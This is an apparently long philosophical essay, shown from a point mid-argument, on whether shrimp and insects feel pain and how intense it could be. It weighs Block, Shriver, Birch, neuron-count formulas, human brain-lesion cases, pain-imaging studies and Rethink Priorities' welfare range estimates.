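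Block calls this difficulty the harder problem of consciousness. The hard problem is to explain why a certain brain state feels like anything, and the harder problem is to judge whether creatures physically unlike us feel anything. His example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek* who behaves like a person but whose brain shares no relevant mechanism with ours. Data's behaviour is a reason to think he is conscious, but we lose that reason once we learn how he works. The physical difference does not justify denying that he is conscious, and Block thinks we cannot even describe the evidence that would settle the matter. A science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar brains. To learn which features of those brains are essential, we would already need to know whether creatures without them are conscious.

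Block says the same problem arises in a more complicated form for real animals such as the octopus. But insects and shrimp are much more like us than Data is. Their nerve cells signal with electricity and chemicals, as ours do. Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that nervous systems are special and that the biological properties important to consciousness occur in many animals, and he examines flies as a case. Block's recent work is compatible with part of this. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), he suggests that consciousness may depend on the electrochemical signalling found in every animal considered a serious candidate for it. Block lists another forthcoming paper, *A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)*, whose title suggests he does not think such signalling settles the question for all of these animals.

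Brian McLaughlin, a critic of Block, argues that similar material is better evidence of consciousness than similar behaviour. We are confident that babies are conscious although they behave very differently from adults, and that a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease has sensations though he hardly behaves at all. We would be much less confident about a robot that behaved exactly like a baby. Block replies that behaviour is still some evidence, because the same feeling might have different physical bases. But McLaughlin is right that much of our confidence about other humans comes from their brains. His view makes the child with hydranencephaly a better candidate for pain than the shrimp, but it doesn't strengthen the case for pain in the person with an insect's wiring.

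We can argue from likeness of material only if we know which likenesses matter. In *Minding Mammals*, Shriver (2006) objects that most arguments from analogy don't establish this, and offers an experiment on rats as a better guide. Rats prefer the dark, so Perry Fuchs and his colleagues put them in a box with a dark half and a light half. The researchers made one paw unusually sensitive, then shocked that paw when the rat was in the dark half and a normal paw when it was in the light half. The rats moved into the light. After the researchers damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, the rats again spent most of their time in the dark, although they still pulled the paw away from each shock.

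Shriver compares these rats to patients who, after surgery on the same region, say that they feel pain but no longer mind it. All mammals have the region, so he infers that they probably mind pain as we do. But Roger had almost none of this region left and still found ice water agonising, which is a problem for this account. The rats may have minded the shocks as much as before but lost the ability to learn from them. If the relevant likeness between a human and a rat is this hard to identify, we should not expect it to be easy to identify between a human and a shrimp. Shriver says that animals without this region might have an equivalent.

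Ancestry is therefore a relevant difference between the child and the shrimp, and it justifies a higher probability of pain for the child. But it is much weaker evidence that the shrimp's pain, if it has any, is mild. Close relatives probably feel pain on a roughly similar scale because they inherited the same biological mechanisms. We can't assume this of a distant relative, whose pain might be weaker or stronger than ours. Distant ancestry widens the range of possible intensities without shifting it towards zero.

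### Damage and design

A human with a simple brain has usually lost part of it, which can do more harm than the absence of that part from a brain that evolved without it, such as a shrimp's. Rats whose cortex is removed soon after birth still walk, eat, groom and play, whereas an adult human who loses as much cortex typically enters a vegetative state. Human brains rely on the cortex for much that a rat's brain can do without it, and a trout has no cortex to rely on.

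This difference can favour the animal. If a child with hydranencephaly felt nothing, the reason might be that her brainstem developed in a brain meant to have a cortex and cannot work properly alone. A trout's brainstem does not have this problem. Neuron counts are misleading in a similar way. Bees, with about a million neurons, can remember a pattern and then pick out a matching one. A human with so few neurons left would be dead or dying, but the bee's brain is complete, so imagining a person who is barely alive and barely aware is a poor guide to the bee.

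Sceptics can also argue that a damaged human brain differs from a brain that evolved to be simple. Neurons use a lot of energy, and natural selection tends to remove whatever an animal can do without. If an unfelt process can make a shrimp flee and guard its wounds, shrimp might never have evolved pain at all. A damaged human brain, however, may still have working parts of a pain system that evolved in our ancestors, even if they no longer help the person.

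Which possibility is more likely depends on whether pain does something that an unfelt process using fewer resources could not. If it does, a well-designed small brain probably has it, and having few neurons is no great obstacle. If it doesn't, natural selection gives us no reason to expect pain in shrimp, and we need another explanation of why we feel it ourselves. Nobody knows whether it does, so the contrast between damage and design justifies neither 99.9 per cent confidence in a low estimate nor a high estimate.

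For the imagined human to be as well designed as a shrimp, natural selection would need to have shaped people with tiny brains over millions of years. Those people would no longer have the brain we inherited, so their being human would tell us little about what they feel. If the person is instead an ordinary human who has lost most of their brain, their ancestry is useful evidence, but they are a poor comparison for an intact animal.

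### Caution and evidence

We may also hesitate to discount the simple-brained person's pain out of caution, like the nurse who gives morphine to a patient who probably feels nothing. Shriver defends acting on such caution. He argues that if it is reasonable to believe that children are trapped in a neighbour's burning house, uncertainty doesn't excuse doing nothing.

Caution about animals works in the same way. Browning and Birch estimate that people farm at least 250 billion decapods a year, and say that boiling them alive and removing their claws probably cause great suffering if the animals can feel. Wrongly denying that decapods are sentient would leave such practices unregulated, while the opposite mistake would burden some businesses with needless rules. Browning and Birch think the first mistake is worse and that this can justify legal protection, but that it would be a confusion to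 use this difference to settle which animals are sentient.

Birch develops the idea in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which applies one framework to patients with disorders of consciousness, fetuses and animals. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for them to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. He counts insects and decapods as candidates. He also says that doctors making important decisions about a patient with a disorder of consciousness should not assume that the patient is incapable of experience.

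Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to decide which precautions are proportionate, so candidates do not automatically receive every possible protection. The precautions must be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat other cases. The consistency requirement resembles the comparison with humans, because if weak signs of feeling are enough for us to give a patient pain relief, we need a reason to ignore equally strong signs in a crab.

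If the human and the shrimp are alike only in that we should be cautious about both, the comparison might still support precautions for shrimp, but not Adelstein's conclusion about what they feel. A defender of this cautious version also has to address differences that have nothing to do with feeling. Pain relief for one patient is cheap, and her doctor has special duties to her. Stunning shrimp before slaughter might also be cheap, but ending shrimp farming would not be. Many people also think that we owe more to other humans than to animals. A defender of the cautious version has to argue against that view, while someone arguing only about what shrimp feel does not.

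Anna would not have to change her estimate under Birch's framework, because it is about whether sentience is a realistic possibility and does not require a figure for the pain's intensity.

Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Rima Basu, argue that moral stakes can affect what we are justified in believing, so that we need more evidence for a belief if a mistake would wrong somebody. This view is called moral encroachment. Adelstein could use it to argue that the stakes make it wrong to believe flatly that the person's pain is mild, and that the enormous number of shrimp makes it wrong to believe the same about them. Moral encroachment is the best way to connect caution with belief, but it is controversial. And even if the evidence is too weak for Anna to assert that shrimp pain is mild, a high standard for asserting it does not make intense pain more probable.

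We can help separate the two kinds of hesitation by imagining that the simple-brained person died three hundred years ago, and that our conclusion about whether their injuries hurt badly will not affect how anyone treats people or animals now. If we would then readily say that the injuries probably did not hurt badly, our earlier hesitation came mostly from caution. If we would be as unsure as before, it came from something else, perhaps evidence or sympathy.

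### Experiments on favouring humans

Sceptics suspect that people treat being human as relevant out of sympathy for their own species. *Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,217 participants, of why people favour humans. Most participants gave priority to humans over animals even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they cared about those capacities more in animals than in humans. Many also thought that members of any species should put their own kind first.

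This preference seems weaker in children. Matti Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save in a series of dilemmas. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs, while the children often chose several dogs over one human. The researchers concluded that people probably acquire the adult view from their society.

These experiments tested whom people would help, not how much pain they think each creature feels. In *Humans First*, the researchers fixed the mental capacities in advance, so participants could choose the humans without thinking that humans feel more. The belief that every species should look after its own seems more like loyalty than a theory about brains. So the results suggest that part of our hesitation about the imagined human is moral concern, but they do not show that we overestimate what such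 a person would feel.

People sometimes attribute surprisingly little mind to a human being. In *More Dead than Dead* (2011), Kurt Gray, Anne Knickman and Daniel Wegner asked 201 people to read about David, a man who had been in a car accident. In one version he recovered, in another he died, and in a third he entered a vegetative state. Readers attributed less of a mind to David when he was in a vegetative state than when he was dead. The story didn't describe him recoiling from injury, which might have changed their answers. But the result is evidence against the idea that a human body always leads us to attribute more mind, and it makes Adelstein's prediction about how we would react to a simple-brained person less certain than it first seems.

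Defenders of the human comparison can reply that prejudice lowers our estimates of animals, and experiments that measured beliefs about minds give them more direct evidence. Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues found in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012) that people attribute weaker mental capacities to animals they consider suitable to eat. Participants who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards also attributed less of a mind to food animals than other participants did. Expecting a meal is no evidence about a cow's mind, so something other than evidence was influencing their judgment.

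People who eat shrimp have a motive to believe that shrimp feel little, so they have good reason to distrust a low estimate that comes from intuition alone. The estimate may still be true. People who never eat shrimp may also believe it, and people who campaign for animals may have a motive to believe the opposite.

Researchers could turn the earlier comparison with an alien into an experiment by describing one brain and one set of reactions, and telling some participants that the creature is human, others that it is an alien, and others that it is an animal. They would ask separately how likely the creature is to feel intense pain, how much its pain matters, and what we should do about it. If the word "human" changed only the answers about what matters and what to do, our hesitation would be moral. If it also raised the estimate of pain, participants might be biased, or they might be assuming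 that a human brain has features that make intense pain more likely and that the description left out. A fuller description of the brain would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Even a clear result would leave open whether to raise the estimate for the animal or lower the one for the human.

### How far to trust the reaction

Our ability to recognise pain developed among people with ordinary brains, who could usually tell us whether we were right. Parents learn what a child's cry means partly because the child soon feels better, or later explains what was wrong. Nobody has ever had such feedback about a person with a shrimp-sized brain, so our reaction to that person relies on a skill learned from very different cases.

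The intuitions of philosophers and scientists are no more reliable. Schukraft points out that theories of consciousness start from intuitions about which creatures are conscious, and that these intuitions differ enormously. Some theories seem to imply that babies and dogs are not conscious, while panpsychism holds that even electrons are conscious to some degree. If experts disagree this much about creatures that exist, a strong intuition about one that could not survive deserves very little weight. Intuitions about a child without a cortex deserve more weight, because carers and doctors can check them against the child's behaviour over the years.

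Better evidence would have to come from the animals. Birch proposes looking in them for abilities that depend on conscious perception in humans. For example, if a tone and a puff of air to the eye overlap, people can learn to blink at the tone without noticing the connection, but if a second passes between them, people seem to learn this only when they are aware of the connection. Other candidates are quickly relearning a rule after it reverses and linking information from different senses, though researchers dispute some of the findings.

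Birch would then test whether bees, for example, have several of these abilities, and try to make a stimulus unconscious by masking it, which means presenting something else so soon afterwards that a human would not notice the first stimulus. If masking switched off all these abilities together but left simpler learning intact, it would be hard to explain why unless bees normally perceive the stimulus consciously. This would be far better evidence than our reaction to an imaginary person, and it would bear on anyone's confidence that insects feel nothing. But Browning and Birch say that scientists still need better ways to separate conscious from unconscious emotion in animals, so a bee that passed all these tests might see its surroundings consciously but feel no pain.

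## Whether fewer neurons mean weaker pain

If pain is weaker in every brain that has fewer neurons, a sceptic could lower the estimated pain of both the imagined human and the shrimp. This would satisfy the symmetry principle without requiring a difference between them, and the sceptic could call our hesitation about the human a mistake. But the evidence for such a law would have to be strong enough to outweigh that hesitation, and it would have to come mainly from humans, because only they can tell us how much something hurts.

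### A formula for the claim

The claim is easiest to examine as a formula:

*I*ₐ / *I*ₕ = (*N*ₐ / *N*ₕ)ᵏ

*N* is the number of neurons in a brain, and *I* is the intensity of the worst pain that brain can produce. The subscripts stand for the animal and an ordinary human. The exponent *k* sets how fast intensity grows with the number of neurons. If *k* is 0, the number of neurons doesn't affect intensity. If *k* is 1, a brain with half the neurons produces pain half as intense, and if *k* is 2, a quarter as intense.

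A shrimp has very roughly a millionth of a human's neurons. Its worst pain would be as intense as a human's if *k* is 0, a millionth as intense if *k* is 1, and a trillionth as intense if *k* is 2. A commenter on Adelstein's essay considers any value from 0 to 2 reasonable, so the formula alone hardly narrows the possibilities.

The exponent *k* need not be a whole number. Anna is 99.9 per cent sure that a shrimp's pain is no more than a hundredth as bad as ours. A millionth raised to the power of one third is a hundredth, so if she bases her confidence on neuron numbers, she has to be 99.9 per cent sure that *k* is at least one third. At that value, a person who lost half of their neurons would still feel pain about 79 per cent as intense as before. Anna therefore has to be almost certain that the loss would weaken pain by at least a fifth.

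It also matters which neurons we count. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the human brain's usual 86 billion neurons. If every neuron counts, a child with hydranencephaly and an intact cerebellum has around four-fifths of the normal number, and her worst pain is about 80 per cent as intense as ours even if *k* is 1. At the same *k*, an elephant's pain would be three times as bad as a human's, because it has three times as many neurons. A sceptic who finds these results absurd can count only the neurons in the cortex, but a shrimp has none, and the formula then gives it no pain for any *k* above zero. This repeats the argument from the missing cortex and has the same weaknesses. It would be best to count the neurons that produce the badness of pain, but nobody knows which those are in humans, let alone how many a shrimp has.

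### People with fewer neurons

A few people are born without a cerebellum, which leaves them with only about a fifth of the usual number of neurons. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who learned she had no cerebellum when she went to hospital with dizziness. She had not walked until she was seven, and her speech was slurred. Published accounts of people with the condition concentrate on movement, speech and learning, and weak pain is not a recognised feature. If every neuron counted and *k* were 2, these people's worst pain would be a twenty-fifth as bad as other people's.

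Damage to the cerebellum in adults seems, if anything, to make pain stronger. Ruth Ruscheweyh and colleagues reported in 2014 that after a stroke there, patients rated heat as more painful than healthy people did.

The most useful witness would be an adult who lost many neurons and could compare pain before and after. If someone born with the condition had always felt pain a fifth as intense as normal, they would never have felt anything worse, and would probably still call their worst pain ten out of ten. According to Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering, the researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point about Harry, the exercising human in Tomasik's example. Shulman observed that if all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, Harry could remember the earlier ones and say that they had been stronger.

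Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Grens reports in *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks* that many children develop thinking and language remarkably well after the operation. A small study found stronger networks in the remaining half than in people with whole brains, so the remaining half may partly make up for the loss.

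Some of these patients feel severe pain. *Central pain in a hemispherectomized patient* (Olausson, 2001) describes a woman whose weak hand hurt when touched. The pain was pricking and burning, and was worse in the cold. On examination, even stroking the hand with a brush caused pain, although she confused warm and cool temperatures on that side. One hemisphere and the lower brain were evidently enough to make a harmless touch hurt. But she is only one patient, and the damage probably caused her abnormal pain. Her case also does not show whether her worst pain was stronger or weaker than other people's.

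The operation is also a poorer test of the formula than it seems. Half of the cortex contains about eight billion neurons, or 9 per cent of the brain's total. If all neurons count, the formula predicts that pain will fall by 9 per cent if *k* is 1 and by about 18 per cent if *k* is 2, which is too little to notice against the day-to-day variation in pain. If only cortical neurons count, the predicted losses are a half and three-quarters, which an adult who could remember earlier pains would be likely to notice. Losses that large are not a known result of the operation, but doctors have rarely checked for them by carefully comparing pain ratings from before and after it.

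In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant who went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Fluid filled most of his skull and had squeezed his brain into a thin layer around the edge. He had an IQ of 75, a job, a wife and two children. Some writers concluded that he was living normally with almost no brain. Critics objected that slow fluid buildup compresses tissue much more than it destroys it, and that much of the damage is to the fibres beneath the cortex. Nobody counted the man's neurons, and he might have had close to the normal number, so his case provides almost no evidence about *k*.

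Ordinary differences between people are a little more informative. In 1997, Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Gundersen estimated that the average woman's cortex has 19 billion neurons and the average man's 23 billion. Their method gives higher totals than some others. If *k* is 1 and pain depends on the number of cortical neurons, women's pain should be about 17 per cent weaker than men's. In many laboratory studies, women rate the same stimulus as slightly more painful than men do. Hormones and social expectations also affect those ratings, and could hide an effect of this size.

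The commenter who allows *k* to vary from 0 to 2 objects to all arguments of this kind. Estimates of the number of neurons in a human brain range from 61 to 99 billion, a factor of about 1.6. Even if *k* were 2, the most intense human experiences would differ by a factor of only 2.6 because of neuron numbers. Comparing people who differ so little tells us almost nothing about an animal with a millionth as many neurons. The objection is right, and people probably differ even less than these estimates suggest, because some of the range comes from disagreement between studies.

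| Value of *k* | Shrimp, with a millionth of a human's neurons | Person with a fifth of the usual neurons | Person with 61 billion, compared with one who has 99 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.000000000001 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

People without a cerebellum make the objection less severe, because including them widens the human range in total neurons to a factor of five. They are some evidence against a *k* of 1 or 2 for total neurons. But humans and shrimp differ by six factors of ten, and these people cover less than one of them. The human evidence also cannot confidently distinguish a *k* of 0 from a *k* of one third, which for a shrimp is the difference between agony and something a hundred times milder.

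Adelstein is right that we don't think people who lose many neurons are vastly less conscious, as long as their brains still work in a similar way. But a *k* of one third doesn't predict that they would be, so his observation is good evidence only against the steepest versions of the formula.

### Brain activity and reported pain

Perhaps only active neurons matter. If so, a pain should be worse when more of the brain responds to it, and scans of people in pain could test this directly.

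In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (2022), Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues applied heat of 48°C to 101 healthy people in a scanner. The volunteers' average pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no brain region that was more active in those who reported more pain, nor did they find a relationship using two methods that look for patterns across the whole brain. The scanner was sensitive enough to detect the difference between 47°C and 48°C within the same person.

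Hoeppli and colleagues have some evidence that the volunteers who gave low ratings felt less pain, rather than using "two" for a feeling that another person would call "eight". Those volunteers also needed a larger rise in temperature above 43°C before they reported a change.

Other groups have found a weak connection. Gim, Lee and colleagues, in *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI, sociodemographic, and psychological factors*, scanned 124 people and found correlations of 0.25 and 0.20 between reported pain and two measures of brain activity (1 would be a perfect match). When they reanalysed the data from Hoeppli's group, they too found no connection, so the method of analysis does not explain the disagreement. Goltermann and Büchel (2024) looked at six studies, only one of which showed a significant link between people's pain and the strength of a known pain pattern.

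The most likely reason for these mixed results is that most studies had too few volunteers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined data from 1,046 people and found that those who reported more pain had stronger responses in many of the usual regions. The highest correlations were about 0.4, so activity in the most strongly linked region accounted for about 16 per cent of the differences in reported pain. A study would need about 280 volunteers to detect half of these links reliably, far more than most had.

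Electrical recordings from the scalp show a similar pattern. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, gave 161 people brief painful laser pulses. One brain wave was larger in people who reported more pain, and the link held when the same people returned a month later. But in another group of 111 people, the size of this wave explained almost none of the differences in reported pain. Signals that tracked each person's pain from one pulse to the next did so in the new group too.

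So more activity usually means more pain within one brain, but it is only weak evidence of more pain when we compare two brains. This makes it hard to infer the intensity of a shrimp's pain from the amount of activity in its nervous system, since the method already works poorly for comparing two humans, who have the same brain regions. The implications for *k* are much less clear, because scanners measure blood flow rather than the number of neurons, and all of the volunteers had similar numbers of neurons. We would also expect these results if activity mattered relative to the rest of a person's brain, which is a different theory from the one in the formula.

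### Shriver's case against counting

In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver makes the most detailed case against relying on neuron counts. He assumes that how much a creature's welfare matters depends on how good or bad its experiences feel, and asks why extra neurons would make them feel better or worse. He found surprisingly few attempts to explain this.

Shriver concludes from studies of brain volume that no simple rule connects volume with the intensity of pain. In one study, twenty minutes of painful stimulation on each of eight days increased the grey matter in several brain regions of healthy volunteers. In another, people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to heat and cold. But people with chronic pain usually have less tissue in the regions linked to pain. Shriver also cites a 2013 study in which a computer program learned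 to recognise physical pain from brain scans with over 90 per cent accuracy. The program had to use areas that became less active during pain as well as areas that became more active, so a measure of total activity would have missed part of the signal.

Shriver's main theoretical argument is a thought experiment about a circuit of eight neurons that turns two inputs into an output. If one of its direct connections is replaced with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always fires when the one before it does, the circuit has 62.5 per cent more neurons but does exactly what it did before. If intensity were proportional to neuron number, the new circuit could take part in pain that was 62.5 per cent worse, and no experiment could ever reveal the difference. Shriver finds this implausible. He adds that a single neuron could do the same job in a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for something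 with no feeling at all, so adding a neuron does not in itself add pain.

A defender of counting can reply that evolution and development remove useless chains of neurons, so extra neurons in a living animal usually add some processing. Shriver accepts that this gives counts some value. But the extra processing might store more memories or control more muscles without making pain worse.

Shriver applies the same reasoning to the signals inside a pain system. A neuron or a behaviour may respond only when thousands of cells fire together, only when a handful fire quickly, or only when one region is active and another is silent. Any of these arrangements could evolve if it made the animal respond suitably to each harm. A shrimp's escape response might need a few dozen neurons where ours needs millions, but we can't tell from either number how bad the harm feels.

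Extra neurons might make a creature's scale of feeling finer. Shriver reports two accounts by the philosopher Henry Shevlin of what would follow. On the compression account, the best and worst feelings stay as far apart as before, and the creature distinguishes more grades between them. On the expansion account, the new grades push the ends further apart, so the worst pain becomes worse. Only expansion would support the formula. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer expansion but has no argument against it, so defending it is the best way to argue that *k* is above zero.

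Intelligence could even weaken pain. Knowing that a pain will stop soon can help a person bear it, and a shrimp presumably can't know this. But people can also dread the next injection or fear that a pain means cancer, so it is hard to say whether understanding makes pain milder overall.

Neuron counts still have one clear use, which is to rule out pain in creatures with too few neurons. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Shriver says that pain seems to require at least some representation of the body, some way of registering intensity, and some connection to behaviour, all of which need neurons. Nobody knows the minimum number, and the formula uses a smooth curve with no such threshold. Shriver recommends using counts as one measure among several, which is reasonable as long as the result isn't treated as a measurement of pain. His case makes high values of *k* look unsupported, but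 it doesn't show that *k* is zero.

### Duplicated and divided brains

Philosophers have other reasons for thinking that a bigger brain contains more suffering. Tomasik's essay repeats an argument by Robert Wiblin, who imagines a mouse and a "Mouse+" that has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can do and more, so perhaps its experiences should count for more. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argues that humans have a greater capacity for pleasure and pain than mice because we have more of the relevant neurons and receptors. Some of the brain's pleasure centres are about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a thousandfold difference that roughly matches the difference in total neurons.

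Such arguments assume that when more tissue does the same job, the feeling is greater. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an imaginary case that tests this assumption. Suppose a computer is running a conscious mind, and someone slides a thin insulator down the middle of every wire, splitting the current into two separate halves that each carry out the same calculations as before. If nothing important has changed, each half must contain half of the original experience, and a mind with thick wires must have more experience than one with thin wires.

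Bostrom rejects that conclusion. He holds that the insulator creates a second mind, because something could now happen in one half without affecting the other. On his view, the number of separate minds matters, not the thickness of the wires. Paul Almond disagrees and thinks a mind with more physical redundancy has more value.

More suffering in total is different from more intense suffering. If Bostrom's computer was feeling a burn before it was divided, there are now two burns, each as bad as the first, so total suffering has doubled but nobody feels anything worse. The same goes for the idea that a human brain contains many smaller minds. If our brains held a million shrimp-sized sufferers, hurting a human might cause a million times as much suffering in total as hurting a shrimp. That would not make the shrimp's pain faint, because each of the million would feel what the shrimp feels.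 This argument also assumes that a shrimp-sized group of neurons can suffer.

Shriver doubts that our brains contain these smaller minds. Scientists who study consciousness usually rely on what people report, but the argument assumes there are feelings inside us that we can never report. He thinks its supporters mostly appeal to a small chance of an enormous amount of suffering, and that equally unlikely possibilities may support the opposite conclusion.

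Even if the parts of a large brain can suffer, they need not all suffer at once. Tomasik imagines a human brain made of a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are in distress at any moment. A punch in the face raises this to 200,000. A punch may put an insect's whole brain in distress. The 100,000 additional sufferers in the human brain are a million to the power of five-sixths, so these invented numbers give a *k* of about 0.83 for the total suffering the punch causes. Tomasik does not take the numbers seriously, but the example is a good reason not to assume that *k* is 1, even if size matters.

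### Pain that fills a small mind

Adelstein suggests that the intensity of pain depends on how much of a mind it takes up. He imagines one creature with 10,000 neurons, all processing pain, and another with ten million, of which 10,000 are processing pain. If *k* is 1 in the formula, the second creature could feel a thousand times more pain. On the share-of-mind view, the first feels more, because pain is all of its experience and only a thousandth of the other's. Tomasik illustrates the same idea with Sam the Snail, who recoils from a shock that Harry the Human would hardly notice.

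The idea that pain is more intense when it fills the mind fits the worst human pain, which leaves room for nothing else. But that pain may fill the mind because it is intense, rather than the other way round. A pain could be the only thing in a simple mind and still be mild, just as a hum can be the only sound in a room and still be faint.

People without a cerebellum also count against this view. If the brain's total size sets the scale, a pain circuit of normal size takes up five times the usual share of their brains, so a stubbed toe should hurt them five times as much. No one has reported this. Adelstein could fairly answer that the cerebellum is not part of the mind, so its absence changes nothing. But he would then need to say which of a shrimp's neurons belong to its mind before he could work out what share of them its pain circuit takes up.

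A Rethink Priorities report on differences in intensity between species found little evidence for either claim the view requires: that intensity depends on the proportion of pain neurons firing, and that small brains are more likely to have a high proportion firing at once. Taken to the limit, the view implies that a system that could only be in pain or not in pain would suffer a cosmic amount, since pain would take up half of everything it could experience. Hardly anyone believes this implication, which Tomasik credits Daniel Dewey with pointing out.

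Small brains may use their neurons more efficiently, which is a stronger reason to think they feel more pain than their size suggests. Tomasik points out that evolution has forced bees to run on very little hardware, just as software for a hearing aid has to be much leaner than software for a supercomputer. Shriver adds that small brains can use more energy for their size and so sustain denser computation. Some invertebrate neurons also send graded signals, while most of ours either fire or do not, so a single neuron may do a different amount of work in a shrimp than in a person.

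Efficiency reduces the gap but does not close it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of a shrimp's neurons work on pain and only a thousandth of a human's do. The ratio of human to shrimp neurons then falls from a million for all neurons to ten thousand for those that work on pain. If *k* is 1, the shrimp's worst pain is still a ten-thousandth as bad as ours. If *k* is one third, it rises from a hundredth to about a twentieth, which is enough to prove Anna wrong.

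### What evolution would favour

Adelstein argues that evolution would have favored intense pain in simple animals. Pain keeps a fish or a shrimp away from harm, as it does humans, and mild discomfort would not drive an animal to protect its life. Richard Dawkins has suggested that simple animals might even need more pain than we do to learn to avoid harm, because they learn more slowly.

Dawkins's suggestion depends on how learning works. In many simple models, the change in behaviour equals the strength of the signal multiplied by a learning rate. A signal of 10 with a rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a signal of 1 with a rate of 1, so an animal can learn a lasting lesson from a weak signal if its learning rate is high. Evolution could have given slow learners either more pain or a higher learning rate, and we can't determine which from crabs' and fish's memory of where they were hurt.

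The Rethink Priorities report argues, more modestly, that evolution is unlikely to produce animals whose feelings are all extremely faint, because a feeling that an animal barely notices would motivate it poorly. People who are born unable to feel pain almost always die young. The report also argues that feelings are unlikely to always be extreme, since overwhelming pain distracts and disables an animal and leads it to make bad decisions. These two conclusions still leave a very wide range of possible intensities.

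Even the lower limit is open to question, since an animal's choices would stay the same if all its feelings were equally weakened. The report questions whether this objection makes sense. In humans, strong motivation and strong feeling go together, and we would think something was wrong with a person who would do anything to escape a mild ache. The report says that anyone who separates the two in insects needs to explain how they became separate.

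People try harder to escape severe pain than mild pain, but this pattern holds within the human range of intensity. Shrimp may also try harder to escape worse pain while feeling all pain more faintly than people do. If an intense range and a faint one led to exactly the same behaviour and required the same resources, natural selection would not favour either. The evolutionary argument therefore needs a further claim about what resources intense feeling requires or what it can do that faint feeling cannot.

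One answer is that feelings can only become so weak before they merge. Shulman noted that if Harry's feelings were ten times weaker, he would lose some gradations, and his smallest pains and pleasures would disappear. An animal that has to tell many degrees of harm apart would then need a wide range. But another commenter on Adelstein's essay thinks this supports low estimates for simple animals. An animal with few competing needs has fewer things to compare, so a coarse scale may be enough for it, perhaps "ignore", "avoid" and "flee at once". Very intense feeling probably requires extra energy or machinery, and selection should favour a less demanding way of producing an urgent response.

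The commenter accepts that a coarse scale can still be wide. A scale with three grades could run from nothing to a mild ache or from nothing to agony, just as a thermometer with three marks could cover ten degrees or a thousand. The argument that fewer neurons mean weaker pain therefore works only if extreme feeling requires a lot of neural resources, and nobody has measured how much it requires. Adelstein can reply that pain occupies only a small share of our own neurons, so it may not require much. The commenter concludes that intense pain in simple animals is a hypothesis to investigate and should not be assumed by default, which seems right.

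Evolution may also have set the intensity of pain for reasons that have little to do with brain size. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal have proposed that some things hurt humans more than they hurt other primates because our distress brings help. Predators prefer injured prey, so heavily hunted animals may have evolved either to hide their pain or to feel less of it. A shrimp has many predators and gets no help from other shrimp when it is injured, so its pain might be milder than a social mammal's, however many neurons it has. But an animal that hides intense pain would look the same as one that feels only mild pain.

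Experiments could show how many grades of harm and benefit an animal distinguishes. The hermit crabs' choices already show more than "ignore" and "flee", and researchers could count the grades by testing enough voltages, shells and smells. If the expansion account were true, an animal with more grades would have a wider range of feeling, so the count would be evidence about intensity. To test that account, researchers would again have to start with humans, by checking whether people who can tell more degrees of pain apart can also feel more intense pain.

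## How low and how confident an estimate can be

Nobody has done the experiments that would link the grades of harm an animal distinguishes to the intensity of its pain, so any figure for a shrimp is partly a guess. The most systematic guesses began with Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, published in January 2023, which covers eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can feel, as a fraction of the same distance in humans. Because it also depends on the best state, it is not quite a measure of pain. If human states run from −50 to +50 and a shrimp's from −9 to +1, the shrimp's range is a tenth of ours, but its worst pain is nearly a fifth as bad as ours.

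### Published estimates for shrimp

The 2023 median estimate for shrimp was 0.031, or about 3 per cent of the human range. The 5th percentile was zero, and the 95th was 1.149, which would mean that shrimp can feel more intensely than we do.

To get these figures, the researchers listed more than 90 traits that might go with stronger or richer feeling, such as caring for young or dropping a habit that no longer brings a reward. Specialists then searched the literature for each trait in each species. Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how a computer program turned their verdicts into numbers. "Likely yes" became a 75 to 100 per cent chance that the species has the trait, and "lean no" a 25 to 50 per cent chance. The program treated traits marked "unknown" as absent. In each of 10,000 runs, it drew a set of traits for the species, added them up, counting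 the most trusted ones five times, and compared the total with the human one.

Eight models used these totals in different ways. One was based on the assumption that pain is worse for animals that lack the mental abilities to put it in context, which produced the very high upper end for shrimp. Most of the others could hardly have produced a figure near a millionth. An animal with a tenth of the human total scores 0.1 if the model divides one total by the other, and 0.001 if it cubes both first. Nobody can test which formula is right. Anna, who is 99.9 per cent sure that a shrimp's pain is very faint, can fairly reply that most of these models started from the assumption that she was wrong.

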